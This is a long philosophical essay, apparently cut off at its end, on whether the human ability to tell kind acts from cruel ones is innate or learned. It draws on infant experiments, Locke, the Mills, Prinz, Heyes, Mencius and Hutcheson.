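# Whether moral discrimination is innate or acquired, and what follows for inferring values from behaviour

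## What is in dispute

Moral discrimination is the ability to tell apart acts, characters or situations by a moral quality such as kindness, cruelty or fairness, whether or not one can say why. Philosophers have disagreed for more than three centuries about where it comes from. Some hold that people are born with it, or with something that develops into it, while others think that people learn it, as they learn manners or the names of colours. Developmental psychologists now also study the question through experiments with infants.

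A three-year-old at nursery sees one playmate hit another and shouts at him to stop. If a teacher asks her what rule he broke, she will probably say that he hit Anna, or that Anna is crying. She cannot offer an explicit principle, meaning a general moral rule that a person can state and give as a reason.

Vaish, Missana and Tomasello (2011), in *Three-year-old children intervene in third-party moral transgressions*, staged a milder version of this scene, with damage to property instead of a blow. A child and two hand puppets each drew a picture or made a clay figure, and then one puppet left the room. The other puppet said it disliked the absent puppet's work and destroyed it. For a second group of children, it destroyed a blank sheet or a spare ball of clay instead. Twelve of 16 three-year-olds protested in the first group and four of 16 in the second. Of those twelve, only four made protests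 that the experimenters coded as normative, the highest grade, while five gave orders and three hinted. Two-year-olds, with ten in each group, showed no such difference. The samples were small and came from one German city, but the results fit what most parents would expect.

### Origin, order and conduct

Three questions arise about the girl at the nursery, and evidence on one of them easily passes for evidence on another.

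The dispute is over whether a person's ability to make moral distinctions is innate, meaning that she did not learn it, or acquired by learning from her own experience, from other people or from practice.

The girl discriminates before she can state a principle, but it remains open whether discrimination or principle comes first in explanation. She may have a tacit rule, a general rule that shapes her judgements even though she cannot state it. Speakers follow the grammar of their own language in roughly this way. If she has such a rule about hitting, it came before the discrimination.

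Finally, there is dispute about what her shout shows about her values, meaning what she cares about for its own sake rather than what she professes or is pressed to do. She may mind that Anna is hurt or that somebody broke a nursery rule, or she may want the teacher's approval. Vaish and colleagues conceded that protesting, and telling on the culprit afterwards, could be reactions to the breach of a social norm rather than signs of concern for the victim. They therefore relied on how the children treated the puppet when it returned. Seven of the 16 children in the first group behaved kindly towards it, and none in the second group did. This helps only partly, because the puppet spoke sadly only when its own work was in the bin, and a child can comfort someone who sounds sad without having judged anybody. *From action to ethics* (Carpendale and Wallbridge, 2023) suggests that in still younger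 children, what adults call helping may at first be an interest in joining in with what other people are doing.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A torturer must tell cruelty from kindness at least as well as anyone else, so a person could have moral discrimination from birth and care about nobody. An inborn moral judgment could also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* distinguishes nativism, a claim about the initial conditions of mental life, from rationalism, a claim about what reason can know. It also describes an old objection to conflating the two, which is that the materials we start with may be there for experience to burn away, like the wild growth on an uncultivated field.

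### What "innate" can mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate" in 1991: present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging through development, common to the species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 candidate definitions and found eight without an obvious fault. Three senses matter most in the dispute about morality.

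"Present at birth" is a poor definition of "innate", although dictionaries favour it. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, point out that animals learn before birth. Mallard ducklings recognise the call of adult mallards better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, even though those calls differ from the adult call in many ways. Much sexual and parental behaviour also appears only in adulthood, yet people still count it as innate.

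A trait present at birth may also be morally neutral. A newborn's ability to form associations, or interest in people, is needed for moral learning but serves many other purposes too. In *Is Morality Innate* (2007), the philosopher Jesse Prinz centres his case on this point. He grants that morality, like every human capacity, depends on biological predispositions, but he thinks none of them should be called a moral faculty.

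Psychologists more often use "innate" to mean "not learned", which is the sense used here. This differs slightly from the biologist's "not acquired". As Ariew notes in *Innateness*, cuts and scratches are unlearned but acquired, and so would a language be if we could get one by swallowing a pill. The standard problem case for the psychologist's definition is Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his brain. He did not learn his new traits, but nobody would call them innate. The philosopher Richard Samuels therefore adds the condition that the trait would develop under normal conditions for the species, and critics have pressed him ever since to say what "normal" means. Learning is also hard to define. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, argues that a narrow definition makes many traits that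 vary between cultures count as unlearned, while a wide one, which counts any uptake of information from the environment as learning, makes many universal and stable traits count as learned.

The remaining sense of "innate" is a disposition that unfolds with growth. Descartes compared innate ideas to gout, which runs in families though no baby has it. Leibniz compared them to veins in a block of marble that mark out the figure of Hercules before the sculptor begins. Puberty arrives late without being learned, and moral discrimination could too. Even if two-year-olds lacked it, that would not show that three-year-olds had learned it. Nor would its appearance at a predictable age prove it innate, since learned abilities can also appear at predictable ages. A belief that everyone comes to hold can also be learned, as people learn from drinking water that it quenches thirst.

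The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes the possibilities by comparing three kinds of songbird. One sings its species' song even if it grows up in silence, another sings it after hearing any song at all, and a third must be tutored by a member of its own species. The second kind needs experience, but that experience only triggers the song and need not include it. Similarly, a child might develop moral discrimination without any particular company, with human company of any sort, or only with adults who single out cruel acts and react to them. The child needs other people in the last two cases, but that need is good evidence of learning only in the last.

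Intuition does not help much in choosing between them. In questionnaire studies described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people called a trait innate if it had any one of several features, such as being typical of the species or resisting changes in the environment, and trained scientists answered much as everyone else did. People were also readier to call a behaviour innate if it was morally good than if it was morally unacceptable. *People's Intuitions About Innateness* (Berent, Platt and Sandoboe, 2019) reports eight experiments in which people rated a trait as less likely to be innate the more they associated it with thinking. Moral discrimination is both admirable and a kind of thinking, so people's intuitions about it are probably unreliable in both directions.

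### The proposal to drop the distinction

Some philosophers and scientists think science should stop sorting traits into innate and acquired. They start from a claim their opponents also accept, that every trait needs both genes and an environment. Sober gives the example of height. If you are six feet tall, it makes no sense to ask how many of those feet came from your genes.

A defender can reply that some traits are still better shielded from the environment than others, and call those innate. But a trait can be shielded from one environmental influence and not another, so whether it counts as innate depends on which influence a researcher happened to study. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird looks more innate than the song sparrow's if we consider the songs of other males, on which it depends little, but less innate if we consider courtship with females, on which it depends heavily.

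Opponents of the distinction object most to the inferences it invites. Someone shows that a trait has one of the properties on Bateson's list and then assumes it has the rest. The psychologist Knight Dunlap objected to this as early as 1919, and the "moral instinct" was one of his examples. Another was pugnacity. He wrote that one author had posited an instinct for it and then inferred that there must always be war. Shea finds the same mistake in reasoning that moves from "this is an adaptation" to "this is innate" to "nobody has to learn it". He thinks this reasoning is especially unsafe for humans, who seem to have evolved to depend on learning. Carpendale and Wallbridge apply the proposal to morality. On their account, morality emerges from interaction between infants and their caregivers, in which biological and social factors shape each other too thoroughly for anyone to separate them.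 Infants are not born with moral knowledge, and culture does not simply impose morality on them.

The philosopher Fiona Cowie would keep the word "innate" as it is, because vague concepts can still lead to good research and this one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the amount of research proves little, since psychologists in the United States and England published more than 600 articles and books on instinct between 1900 and 1920, and hardly anyone cites them now. Dhein's better defence, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, is that finding one property from the list can be a reason to test for the others, so long as the researcher treats them as hypotheses. He also argues that the classic criticism applies only to research on how behaviour develops. That argument doesn't help here, because the origin of moral discrimination is a question about development.

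Two papers offer repaired definitions of innateness. *Conceived this way* (Northcott and Piccinini, 2018) makes a trait innate to the degree that factors within the organism at its origin cause it. *Should we eliminate the innate* (Khalidi, 2009) keeps the word for mental capacities that can be triggered by input that is poor compared with the resulting capacity. Khalidi's definition suits the moral case well, but applying it requires judging how much information a child gets from a scolding or a frown, which Khalidi admits is hard to measure.

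If the word "innate" were dropped, as proposed, most of the dispute would survive as smaller questions. One is which experiences a child could do without and still come to tell kind acts from cruel ones. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen came to think that experiments which deprive an animal of some experience support conclusions only about what was not needed. Another question is where the information came from. Shea adds a source that the old contrast between genes and individual learning leaves out, which is what a culture has accumulated and hands on. A third is whether children learn morality with general-purpose abilities or with something specific to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* treats this third question as one to settle separately for each domain, so the answer for morality may differ from the answer for knowledge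 of other minds.

The two modern camps disagree on that last question. Moral nativism holds that some capacity or content specific to morality is innate. Moral empiricism holds that moral discrimination comes from general learning from experience, and that nothing specific to morality is innate. Both sides accept that babies are born with something. According to *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, nativists have proposed innate principles of harm avoidance, fairness, group loyalty and authority. Critics attribute the infant behaviour that nativists cite to early experience, or to innate knowledge of some other kind. Nativists have to show separately that a trait is innate and that it is specific to morality. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* illustrates this with the biases that guide whom children copy when they learn norms. It interprets the evidence as showing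 that these biases are either innate and general, or specific to norms and culturally learned, and neither combination would make moral nativism true.

### Four positions

The debate has four main positions. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that moral discrimination is learned, and Prinz defends a similar view today. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson held that people have a moral sense, a natural power to approve or disapprove of characters and acts without reasoning from principles. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail propose a moral grammar, an innate system of tacit rules modelled on Noam Chomsky's account of language. Aristotle and, more recently, John McDowell hold that moral discernment comes from upbringing and practice, and that no set of rules can capture it.

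| Position | Origin | Order | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Acquired, by general learning | Left open: a child may pick up reactions first or rules first | Locke, Prinz |
| Moral sense | Innate power of approval and disapproval | Discrimination first; people form principles afterwards | Hutcheson |
| Moral grammar | Innate tacit rules | Tacit rules, then discrimination, then explicit principles if any | Dwyer, Mikhail |
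| Training | Acquired, by upbringing and practice | Discrimination first; principles never fully catch up | Aristotle, McDowell |

Aristotle has his own row because he fits badly among the empiricists. He rejected Plato's view that learning is recollection of what the soul already knows, but his views of perception and reason differ so much from Locke's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not place him at the start of the empiricist tradition. No row covers the view, which Locke attacked, that explicit principles are in the mind from birth, ready for anyone to consult. Leibniz replied to Locke by distinguishing what is innate in us from what we know innately, and the idea of a tacit rule needs much the same distinction.

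The table also shows that moral discrimination can come before principles and still be acquired. Aristotle's view combines the two, and an empiricist's can too. The girl at the nursery discriminates before she has any principle, but this shows that her ability is innate only if the one way to learn a moral distinction is to learn a principle and apply it. Children plainly learn other distinctions without principles. They learn to tell dogs from cats and a local accent from a strange one, and few adults could state the rule for either.

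A nativist, who holds that moral discrimination is innate, has to argue that a child has seen and heard too little to have learned to make moral distinctions from experience. Philosophers call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It is hard to make about a three-year-old, who has had three years of being scolded and comforted and of seeing other people frown. A baby of a few months has had far less of this experience, which is the main reason psychologists turned to infants to study the question.

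## The view that moral discrimination is learned

John Locke argued that nobody is born knowing a moral rule. He made his case in *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter in the first book of the *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690). "Practical" here means "concerning action". His opponents believed that God had stamped certain truths on every mind, and their evidence was the claim that everyone accepts them. Locke believed that there are moral truths and that people could prove them, much as they prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he thought the proof takes work and many people never do it.

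### Locke against inborn principles

Locke argued that no moral rule is accepted by everybody. The best candidate he could find was justice, including the keeping of contracts, which even thieves observe among themselves. But he thought thieves observe it because they need it to hold a gang together, and that a highwayman who deals fairly with his partner and then robs the next honest traveller has not made justice his principle. Locke also considered the duty of parents to look after their children, but the Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants outdoors to die, and their neighbours did not condemn them. He allowed that people often break rules they accept, but he did not believe that a whole society could openly approve of breaking a rule that every member knew to be binding.

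Many of Locke's other cases came from travel books, and some are lurid, such as a tale of people in Peru who fattened children to eat them. Carey, in *Locke, Shaftesbury, and Hutcheson*, notes that the ancient sceptics had used the same stock of examples, including infanticide, parricide, incest and cannibalism. Discarding the doubtful cases does little harm to Locke's argument, because he needs only one real society as a counterexample to each rule.

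Locke assumed that an innate moral principle "cannot but be known to every one", so his argument works only against principles that people must be aware of holding. People could have an innate tacit rule and still reject it if it were stated to them. Locke also pointed out that even universal agreement on a principle would hardly prove it innate.

Locke next argues that we can fairly ask for a reason for any moral rule. Someone who hears for the first time that he should treat others as he would like them to treat him can ask why without seeming foolish, whereas nobody in his right mind asks why a thing cannot both be and not be. Locke gives the example of keeping one's word. A Christian will say that God requires it, a follower of Hobbes that the state will punish you if you don't, and an ancient philosopher that breaking it is beneath human dignity. All three accept the rule, but each bases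 it on a different reason.

This is a good argument that moral rules are not self-evident. To conclude that they are not innate, Locke also needs the premise that every innate principle is self-evident, which is doubtful. Someone with an unlearned fear of heights can still ask whether the fear is reasonable. A request for reasons concerns whether a rule is true or binding, not how it got into the mind.

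Locke denied that conscience shows moral principles to be innate, even though it troubles people who break a rule in secret. He held that conscience is only "our own opinion or judgment" of whether our acts are right. People may reach that opinion by reasoning, or pick it up from their upbringing, their company and the customs of their country, and it will trouble them just the same. Guilt is therefore no evidence of where the belief behind it came from. Locke added that if conscience proved principles innate, contrary principles would be innate, since some people conscientiously do what others conscientiously avoid. But he did not explain why an opinion about one's own conduct should hurt when an opinion about triangles does not.

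Some of Locke's opponents said that bad education and custom can wear innate principles away. Locke replied that if nothing can erase them, we should find them in everyone, and if custom can erase them, we should find them clearest in young children and uneducated people, whom custom has touched least. He was sure that daily observation contradicted both predictions, though he described no observations of children. This argument has a wider scope than his others because it applies to an inborn moral sense or inborn tacit rules as well as to principles that people can state.

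### What Locke left innate

Locke wrote that nature has given everyone "a desire of happiness and an aversion to misery", and that people find some things welcome and others unwelcome from their first sensations. He was willing to call these desires innate practical principles, but he denied that they are principles of knowledge. A baby who turns away from a bitter taste, for example, holds no belief about bitterness that could be true or false.

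He also did not think these inclinations were moral. He wrote that people's appetites, left unchecked, would overturn all morality, and that moral laws restrain them with rewards and punishments. (The Confucian philosopher Xunzi had a similarly low view of untrained desire.) He also used the inclinations as evidence that moral truths are not innate. Everyone feels the pull of pleasure and pain all the time, he argued, so if nature had also printed moral truths on the mind, we ought to notice them working just as constantly.

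The concession did little to weaken Locke's case against the opponents he had in view, but it left his argument incomplete. An inborn dislike of seeing others hurt would count as an inclination by his own definition, and a child who had it could tell a cruel act from a kind one without knowing any principle. Hutcheson later proposed a moral sense of roughly this kind. Carey explains that Hutcheson accepted Locke's criticism of innate principles but still held that moral feeling is natural.

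Locke described how people come to mistake what they have learned for something innate. Adults teach a child doctrines as soon as she can understand anything, and some of these come from nothing better than "the superstition of a nurse". Everyone she respects treats them as beyond question. When she grows up and examines her own mind, she finds nothing older than these doctrines, because the teaching began before her memories did, and she concludes that God or nature put them there. If he is right, asking adults how deep their moral convictions feel cannot settle the dispute. But his account concerns doctrines that people teach in words, and the girl at the nursery, who could only say that her playmate hit Anna, does not seem to have such a doctrine.

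### How association could build a moral feeling

In 1749 the physician David Hartley proposed that people acquire the moral sense itself. According to Romantic Circles, a scholarly website on Romantic literature, he explained this by the association of ideas and a theory of vibrations in the body, and Joseph Priestley's 1775 abridgment made the theory widely known. Association is the tendency of ideas that have often occurred together to bring each other to mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral sense in Hartley's psychology is one of six emotional patterns that can reshape one another, as sympathy reshapes self-interest.

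James Mill worked out the steps in the chapter *The Acts of Our Fellow-Creatures* of his *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. His son John Stuart Mill later edited the book and added notes, in which he quoted other passages by his father and corrected him in places. Both wrote about moral acts in general, but we can follow the steps for one act, lying.

Suppose the girl's parents tell her that lying is wrong and speak harshly of liars. After enough repetition, thinking of a lie makes her think of blame. When she lies and they scold her, she also comes to associate the idea of herself lying with the idea of herself in disgrace. James Mill thought this association is what we call blameworthiness. Her parents punish her too, and other people stop doing her favours when they catch her lying, so she associates lying with losing the good will that most of her comforts depend on. She sees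 adults treat one another the same way, and she meets hardly any exceptions.

J. S. Mill thought that the bad feeling eventually moves from the consequences of a harmful act to the act itself, much as some people first want money for what it buys and then come to love it for its own sake. The girl will then dislike the idea of lying even when nobody could find her out. Mill called such an aversion disinterested because it no longer depends on any harm she expects to suffer. His account also explains, as Locke's did not, that a guilty conscience hurts because blame and punishment once hurt.

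All this can happen before she can say what is wrong with lying, and James Mill believed that most people never get much further. J. S. Mill also pointed out that if a society blames something harmless, its members will come to hate it as disinterestedly as if it deserved the blame.

The philosopher Alexander Bain, who also wrote notes for the edition, doubted that self-interest could produce so much concern for others. He argued that if kindness grew out of associations with our own advantage, the most prudent people would be the kindest, but less prudent people are often kinder. He added that we pity criminals whose punishment protects us, and that children respond to the sight of misery though nobody has taught them that doing so benefits them. Bain also recalled a story about Hobbes, who gave sixpence to an old beggar and explained that he was relieving his own discomfort at the sight.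 Bain answered that such discomfort is usually easier to bear than the sacrifices people make to help.

J. S. Mill conceded that care for others is, in a sense, "as much an ultimate fact of our nature, as care for ourselves", though it needs a lot of strengthening by association. He still denied that sympathy is the same as moral feeling. Moral feeling also requires the child to connect another person's pain with her own act as its cause, and this connection must become a motive to refrain. By then the empiricists had accepted an inborn concern for other people, which went beyond the inborn desire for happiness that Locke had allowed.

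### Prinz on trained emotions

Prinz has a similar but more complex theory. On his view, to think stealing wrong is to be disposed to feel guilt or shame if you steal, and anger or some other emotion of blame if somebody else does. A mature attitude also covers thefts between strangers and includes feelings about feelings, such as anger at a thief who isn't sorry.

Prinz cites an experiment by Wheatley and Haidt, who hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an arbitrary word such as "often". When the word appeared in a story, they judged the characters more harshly, and even condemned people whom a control group described favourably. He also cites research on psychopaths, who have weak negative emotions and, in Blair's work, fail to distinguish moral rules from conventions. These findings support the claim that emotion influences moral judgement, but they do not show that a moral judgement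 consists of emotion, which Prinz defends on conceptual grounds. He says that someone who feels rage at people who do a certain thing, and would feel guilty doing it herself, already thinks it wrong, whereas someone convinced that an act would maximise happiness might still think it wrong.

Prinz thinks children first acquire such attitudes through conditioning. When a child misbehaves, her parents threaten her or withdraw affection. She comes to feel bad about the act, and from this she develops remorse and guilt. Later she can have emotions about her emotions. For example, a person brought up to feel hostile to gay people may feel guilty about the hostility, and the guilt can weaken it. Because people are good at imagining themselves in a victim's place, they also become angry on behalf of strangers, which Prinz thinks monkeys generally don't do. People already have some social inclinations,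 such as returning favours, that a culture can turn into duties.

Prinz argues that morality can be a product of training even though every society has one. Most cultures also have fire, weapons and clothing, and nobody supposes that those are innate. People everywhere face similar problems with similar minds. A society falls apart if its members attack each other at will, and people ordinarily have little to gain from attacking their neighbours, so rules against harm would appear without any inborn prohibition. He also doubts that the prohibition is really universal. He thinks it amounts to "do no harm except when it is all right to" once we add all the exceptions that cultures have made for war, punishment, initiation and sport.

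In discussing incest, Prinz separates inclinations from moral rules, much as Locke did. Inbreeding is harmful, so evolution may well have given people a tendency to avoid sex with close relatives. But people don't need a rule against something they have no wish to do. We avoid rotten food without condemning anybody who eats it. To create a taboo, a society also has to punish offenders and teach them to feel ashamed. Prinz cites a survey by Thornhill in which only 44% of cultures in a large sample had a taboo on incest within the immediate family. He treats rules about purity in the same way. People feel disgust at things like rotting meat without being taught, and a society can extend that disgust to a practice it dislikes by emphasizing how the practice resembles those things.

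These explanations block a quick inference from "everyone has it" to "it is innate", but they do not establish that children learn morality this way. Prinz acknowledges this, describing part of his discussion of harm as armchair speculation and his positive theory as sketchy.

### Heyes on what passes between people

Prinz says fairly little about what a child takes from the adults who train her. The psychologist Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, distinguishes learning *from* other people, in which they pass on a competence they have, from learning *about* them. We can tell which has happened by asking whether the child would have learned just as well if the others had lacked the competence. Nobody can learn to read aloud by listening to people who cannot read. But a child could learn to recognise faces by looking at people who cannot recognise faces themselves because of brain injuries,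 since she is only learning about faces.

The girl could learn about lying in either of these ways. If her friends stop believing her after she lies to them, she has learned something about people, which she could have learned even among those who saw nothing immoral in lying. If she notices her father wince at a lie, and he winces because he disapproves, she has begun to acquire his disapproval.

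Adults may teach children moral distinctions without intending to. Heyes writes of morality "leaking" out of adults through their tone, faces and choice of words. In a study by Chalik and Rhodes, parents talked through a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were as likely to say that a character should help members of another group as members of his own. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why he should help his own group, probably without being aware of it. Children of that age do express a stronger sense of duty towards their own group.

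Heyes also defends simple reward and punishment as a way of learning morality. Ho and colleagues imagined a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. They objected that if praise were just another reward, she would stop sharing once he was no longer there. Heyes answers that when researchers stop rewarding a behaviour, rats and pigeons keep doing it for a long time, especially if the rewards came only some of the time. Things that regularly accompany a reward also become rewarding, and for the daughter these might include her playmates' eager faces. This resembles James Mill's claim that feelings spread from an end to its means, but with animal experiments to support it. Heyes admits that a habit of sharing toys falls short of a general norm of sharing.

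Learning from others matters to her because it makes cultural evolution possible. If people learn moral beliefs from each other, some beliefs may spread and others die out, and over generations a morality could come to work better without any genetic change. She uses "gadget" to mean a mental ability that culture has built in this way from older, genetically inherited parts. She says she read the literature for about a year to find out whether morality is a gadget but could not tell, partly because researchers seldom observe what children see and hear in daily life. She also accepts that general learning might only fill in the local details of a genetically inherited moral template, so evidence that children learn a lot from adults would not by itself refute nativism.

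### Whether the concessions give the case away

Prinz grants that people have inborn sympathy, anger and disgust, and may be naturally inclined to care about each other and return favours. A nativist might say that he has conceded the main point, because these traits sound like most of a moral sense.

Prinz would answer by comparing morality to two animal acts. Researchers have trained pigeons to play toy pianos, which the birds learn through a general ability to repeat whatever brings a reward. In a flea circus, fleas appear to play catch because the trainer has coated the ball with a chemical they dislike, and each one knocks it away. Their avoidance of the chemical is innate, but nobody would say they have an innate ability to play catch. He thinks children similarly build morality partly with general learning and partly with emotions that evolved for other uses. For example, we get angry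 at people who merely obstruct us, and we feel sympathy for the sick without judging anyone. If moral nativism requires something innate that is specific to morality, Prinz can accept that the learning ability and the emotions are innate and still reject nativism.

Guilt is harder for him to explain because he counts it among the moral emotions, so his view requires that children build it from simpler feelings such as fear of punishment or sadness at lost affection. If children felt guilt without developing it this way, or were angry at a wrong done to a stranger before anyone had trained them, something specific to morality would be innate.

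Heyes thinks less is innate than Prinz or J. S. Mill do, because she doubts that even feeling another's distress is inborn. Newborns cry when they hear crying, which looks like early sympathy. But in a study by Simner, they cried more at recordings of their own cries than at those of another newborn, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. This is easier to explain if babies have heard themselves cry while distressed and learned to associate the sound with the feeling than if they are concerned for others. Adults' responses are also easy to change. In an experiment by Englis and colleagues, people saw someone smile while they themselves grimaced, or the reverse, and after only 16 such trials they tended to grimace at smiles and smile at grimaces. This is weaker evidence than the newborn study, because innate responses can be changeable too.

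If Heyes is right about sympathy, children are born with roughly what Locke allowed, which was a capacity for pleasure and pain and a general ability to learn. Rats have these too but do not appear to have a morality, so an empiricist still has to explain what makes children different. Prinz would point to children's greater intelligence and their skill at taking another's perspective. Heyes argues that children learn even this understanding of other minds from the people around them, as they learn language.

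## The view that people are born with a moral sense

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who taught in China in the fourth century BC, asked his listeners to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He thought anybody would feel alarm and pity, and not from a selfish wish to gain favour with the child's parents, win a good name among the neighbours or avoid hearing the child's screams. Mencius gave no separate argument for ruling out these motives, but the suddenness of the sight gives some reason to do so. The alarm comes before the onlooker has had time to think about parents or neighbours, and before there is any scream to hear.

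### Mencius on sprouts

Mencius inferred that everyone has the beginnings of goodness, which he called sprouts, and he named four of them. Compassion can grow into benevolence, shame into righteousness, deference into propriety, and the tendency to approve and disapprove into wisdom. He thought people have the four sprouts just as they have four limbs, but that the sprouts need tending. King Xuan of Qi once saw an ox on its way to slaughter, could not bear its frightened look, and told his men to use a sheep instead. The same king neglected his subjects, and Mencius told him to extend to them the compassion he had already felt for the ox.

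Cruel people are a difficulty for this view. Mencius compared them to Ox Mountain, which was once covered in trees. People cut the trees down and cattle ate the new shoots, so visitors supposed that nothing had ever grown there. In the same way, a man whose surroundings have worn away his compassion looks as if he never had any. Mencius would have accepted Locke's later test, that an inborn moral sense should show most clearly in young children. He said that children small enough to carry already love their parents without being taught.

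Mencius's example of the child at the well shows less than he wanted. The onlooker is an adult who has lived among other people all his life, and his quick reaction shows only that he isn't reasoning at that moment. Fluent readers also understand words at a glance, though they had to learn to read. The example is also an odd choice for showing moral discrimination, because nobody in it has done anything kind or cruel. Someone might feel alarm for the child and still see no moral difference between a man who pushed her and a man who stumbled against her. So if the example supports anything inborn, it is compassion. It gives little support to an inborn tendency to approve and disapprove, which is the sprout that matters most here.

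### Hutcheson's argument for a sense

The Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote mainly about approval and disapproval. His opponents, chiefly Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville, traced all moral approval to self-interest. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson answered them by comparing cases in which the advantage to us is the same but our feelings differ.

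Our feelings about people depend on more than how much they benefit or harm us. If two men do us the same service, one because he is fond of us and the other because somebody forced him, we feel differently about them even though we gain equally from both. A blow from a neighbour may hurt no more than a falling roof tile, but we resent only the neighbour. We admire a generous friend and not a fertile field, though both are useful. If approval were a matter of profit, a traveller who dug up an ancient miser's treasure ought to think the miser a hero, since he has gained more from him than from any hero of Greek legend.

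In another of Hutcheson's comparisons, persecuted craftsmen take refuge in our country and teach us trades that enrich nearly everyone. The citizens of a nearby state fight a long war against a tyrant and found a republic that takes away some of our trade. Hutcheson was sure that his readers would admire the republicans more, even though the craftsmen served their interest better.

He also argued that nobody can be bribed into this kind of approval. A greedy man who dislikes a business will change his mind once he hears of a large enough profit. A reward may also get him to cheat an orphan, but it will not make him think it right, any more than a doctor's advice makes a foul medicine taste pleasant. This seems a little too confident, since people often do come to approve of what pays them. Hutcheson had noticed this, and replied that they do so by gradually taking up the moral principles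 of their new party, never by citing their own gain as a justification.

Approval, then, comes at first sight, without choice or any thought of our own advantage. Hutcheson defined a sense as a disposition of the mind to receive ideas from objects "independent on our Will". Approval fits this definition, so he called the power behind it a moral sense. But the definition is very wide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he also counted senses of beauty, honour and dignity, and a "publick sense" that makes us glad when others are happy. Even an acquired taste for strong coffee would fit the definition, so Hutcheson needed a further argument to show that the moral sense is inborn.

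He found one in his theory of beauty. He argued that custom and education can attach our likes and dislikes to new objects but can never give us a new kind of perception. They can convince someone that a wholesome dish will make him sick, because he already knows what sickness feels like, but they could never give a man born blind a prejudice against scarlet. Similarly, if we began with only ideas of our own advantage, education could make us better at spotting it but could not make us admire anybody.

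Hutcheson's argument depends on approval being simple, as a colour is, and his opponents denied that. In 1731 the clergyman John Gay replied that people first approve of what benefits them, then forget the benefit and keep the approval. Hartley took up the idea, and the Mills' account of lying has the same structure. If Gay was right, the moral sense could be acquired even if all of Hutcheson's comparisons were accurate. They show that an adult who approves of something isn't thinking of her own gain, but her approval may have begun with that gain.

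Hutcheson's discussion of incest still provides an argument against Gay. Without a moral sense, he wrote, we might avoid incest as harmful to ourselves, but we would hate people who commit it no more than we hate a bankrupt merchant. Fear and prudence can teach us to avoid an act, but blaming the person who commits it takes something more, and an empiricist has to explain where that comes from. Prinz answers that anger is innate and training only directs it, which is a larger inborn contribution than Gay had in mind.

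### Natural, but not an innate idea

Hutcheson accepted Locke's denial of innate ideas. The moral sense, he wrote, no more requires "innate Ideas, Knowledge, or practical Proposition" than the other senses do. A baby enjoys honey without being taught to, even though it isn't born with the idea of sweetness. People can likewise enjoy a regular shape without knowing any geometry. On this view, we are born with a readiness to be pleased or displeased by certain actions when we come across them.

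Hutcheson could therefore agree with Locke that moral opinions differ enormously between countries, and that this is good evidence against innate principles, while denying that it is evidence against a moral sense. He thought that people everywhere approve of what looks to them like benevolence but disagree about what does good, whose good counts and what God commands. The Spartans let boys get away with skilful theft because they cared little for property and a great deal about raising hardy, resourceful young men. Greeks and Romans approved of enslaving people they thought of as barbarians. In countries where people kill the old, they believe they are sparing them something worse. Locke attributed robbers' fair dealing with one another to necessity alone, but Hutcheson saw a moral sense at work in it, since robbers think of their own party as generous and brave and of honest people as mean.

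This makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can find some appearance of benevolence behind almost any custom. Hutcheson did at least say what would refute it, namely a country where people torture and murder for no advantage and uninvolved spectators don't mind. He specified spectators because he thought conduct a poor guide to moral opinion. He doubted that anyone could find even a club like that. He was probably right, but a reaction that everyone shares may still be learned.

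Hutcheson offers little direct evidence about children. He wrote that as soon as they understand language, they side with the kind characters in stories and detest the cruel and the treacherous, even if nobody has told them about God or the law. In his preface, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), he explained why an innate moral sense would seem learned. Babies perceive tastes and sounds at once but take much longer to notice characters and motives, so the moral sense could be present from birth with nothing to work on. This is a fair point, but the delay also weakens the evidence from stories, because a child who can follow a story has already spent years hearing adults praise some people and scold others. She also usually hears the story from an adult, whose tone of voice may influence which characters she likes.

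Scholars disagree about how much innateness Hutcheson was claiming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* takes him to mean that people are born with the moral sense, which God implanted as a capacity for pleasure and not as an idea. Hutcheson preferred the word "natural". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from his *Essay* of 1728, he called a disposition natural if our constitution inclines us to it before any choice of ours, or if it comes from principles that neither our own "art" nor anyone else's has produced in us. This definition does not mention birth. It rules out deliberate training, but less clearly rules out what a child learns by accident, as when she notices her father wince at a lie. But elsewhere Hutcheson said that the moral sense does not come from custom, education or example, so he probably meant to exclude accidental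 learning as well.

Philosophers also disagree about what the inborn moral sense does. William Frankena argued in 1955 that Hutcheson's moral sense only produces a special pleasure, which people express when they call an act good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reading is wrong, because Hutcheson defined goodness as a quality in actions that causes approval, and later wrote that a beautiful thing pleases us because it is already beautiful. Hutcheson's contemporary Catharine Trotter Cockburn took the moral sense to be a blind instinct that acts without judgement. Boeker (2022), in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense*, thinks this is unfair. In Hutcheson's system, instincts move people to act, while the moral sense approves or disapproves of something in particular, so it is neither an instinct nor obviously blind.

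Choosing between these readings may not settle whether the moral sense is innate, because some of them are more about what "good" means than about where approval comes from.

### Burnet's demand for a test

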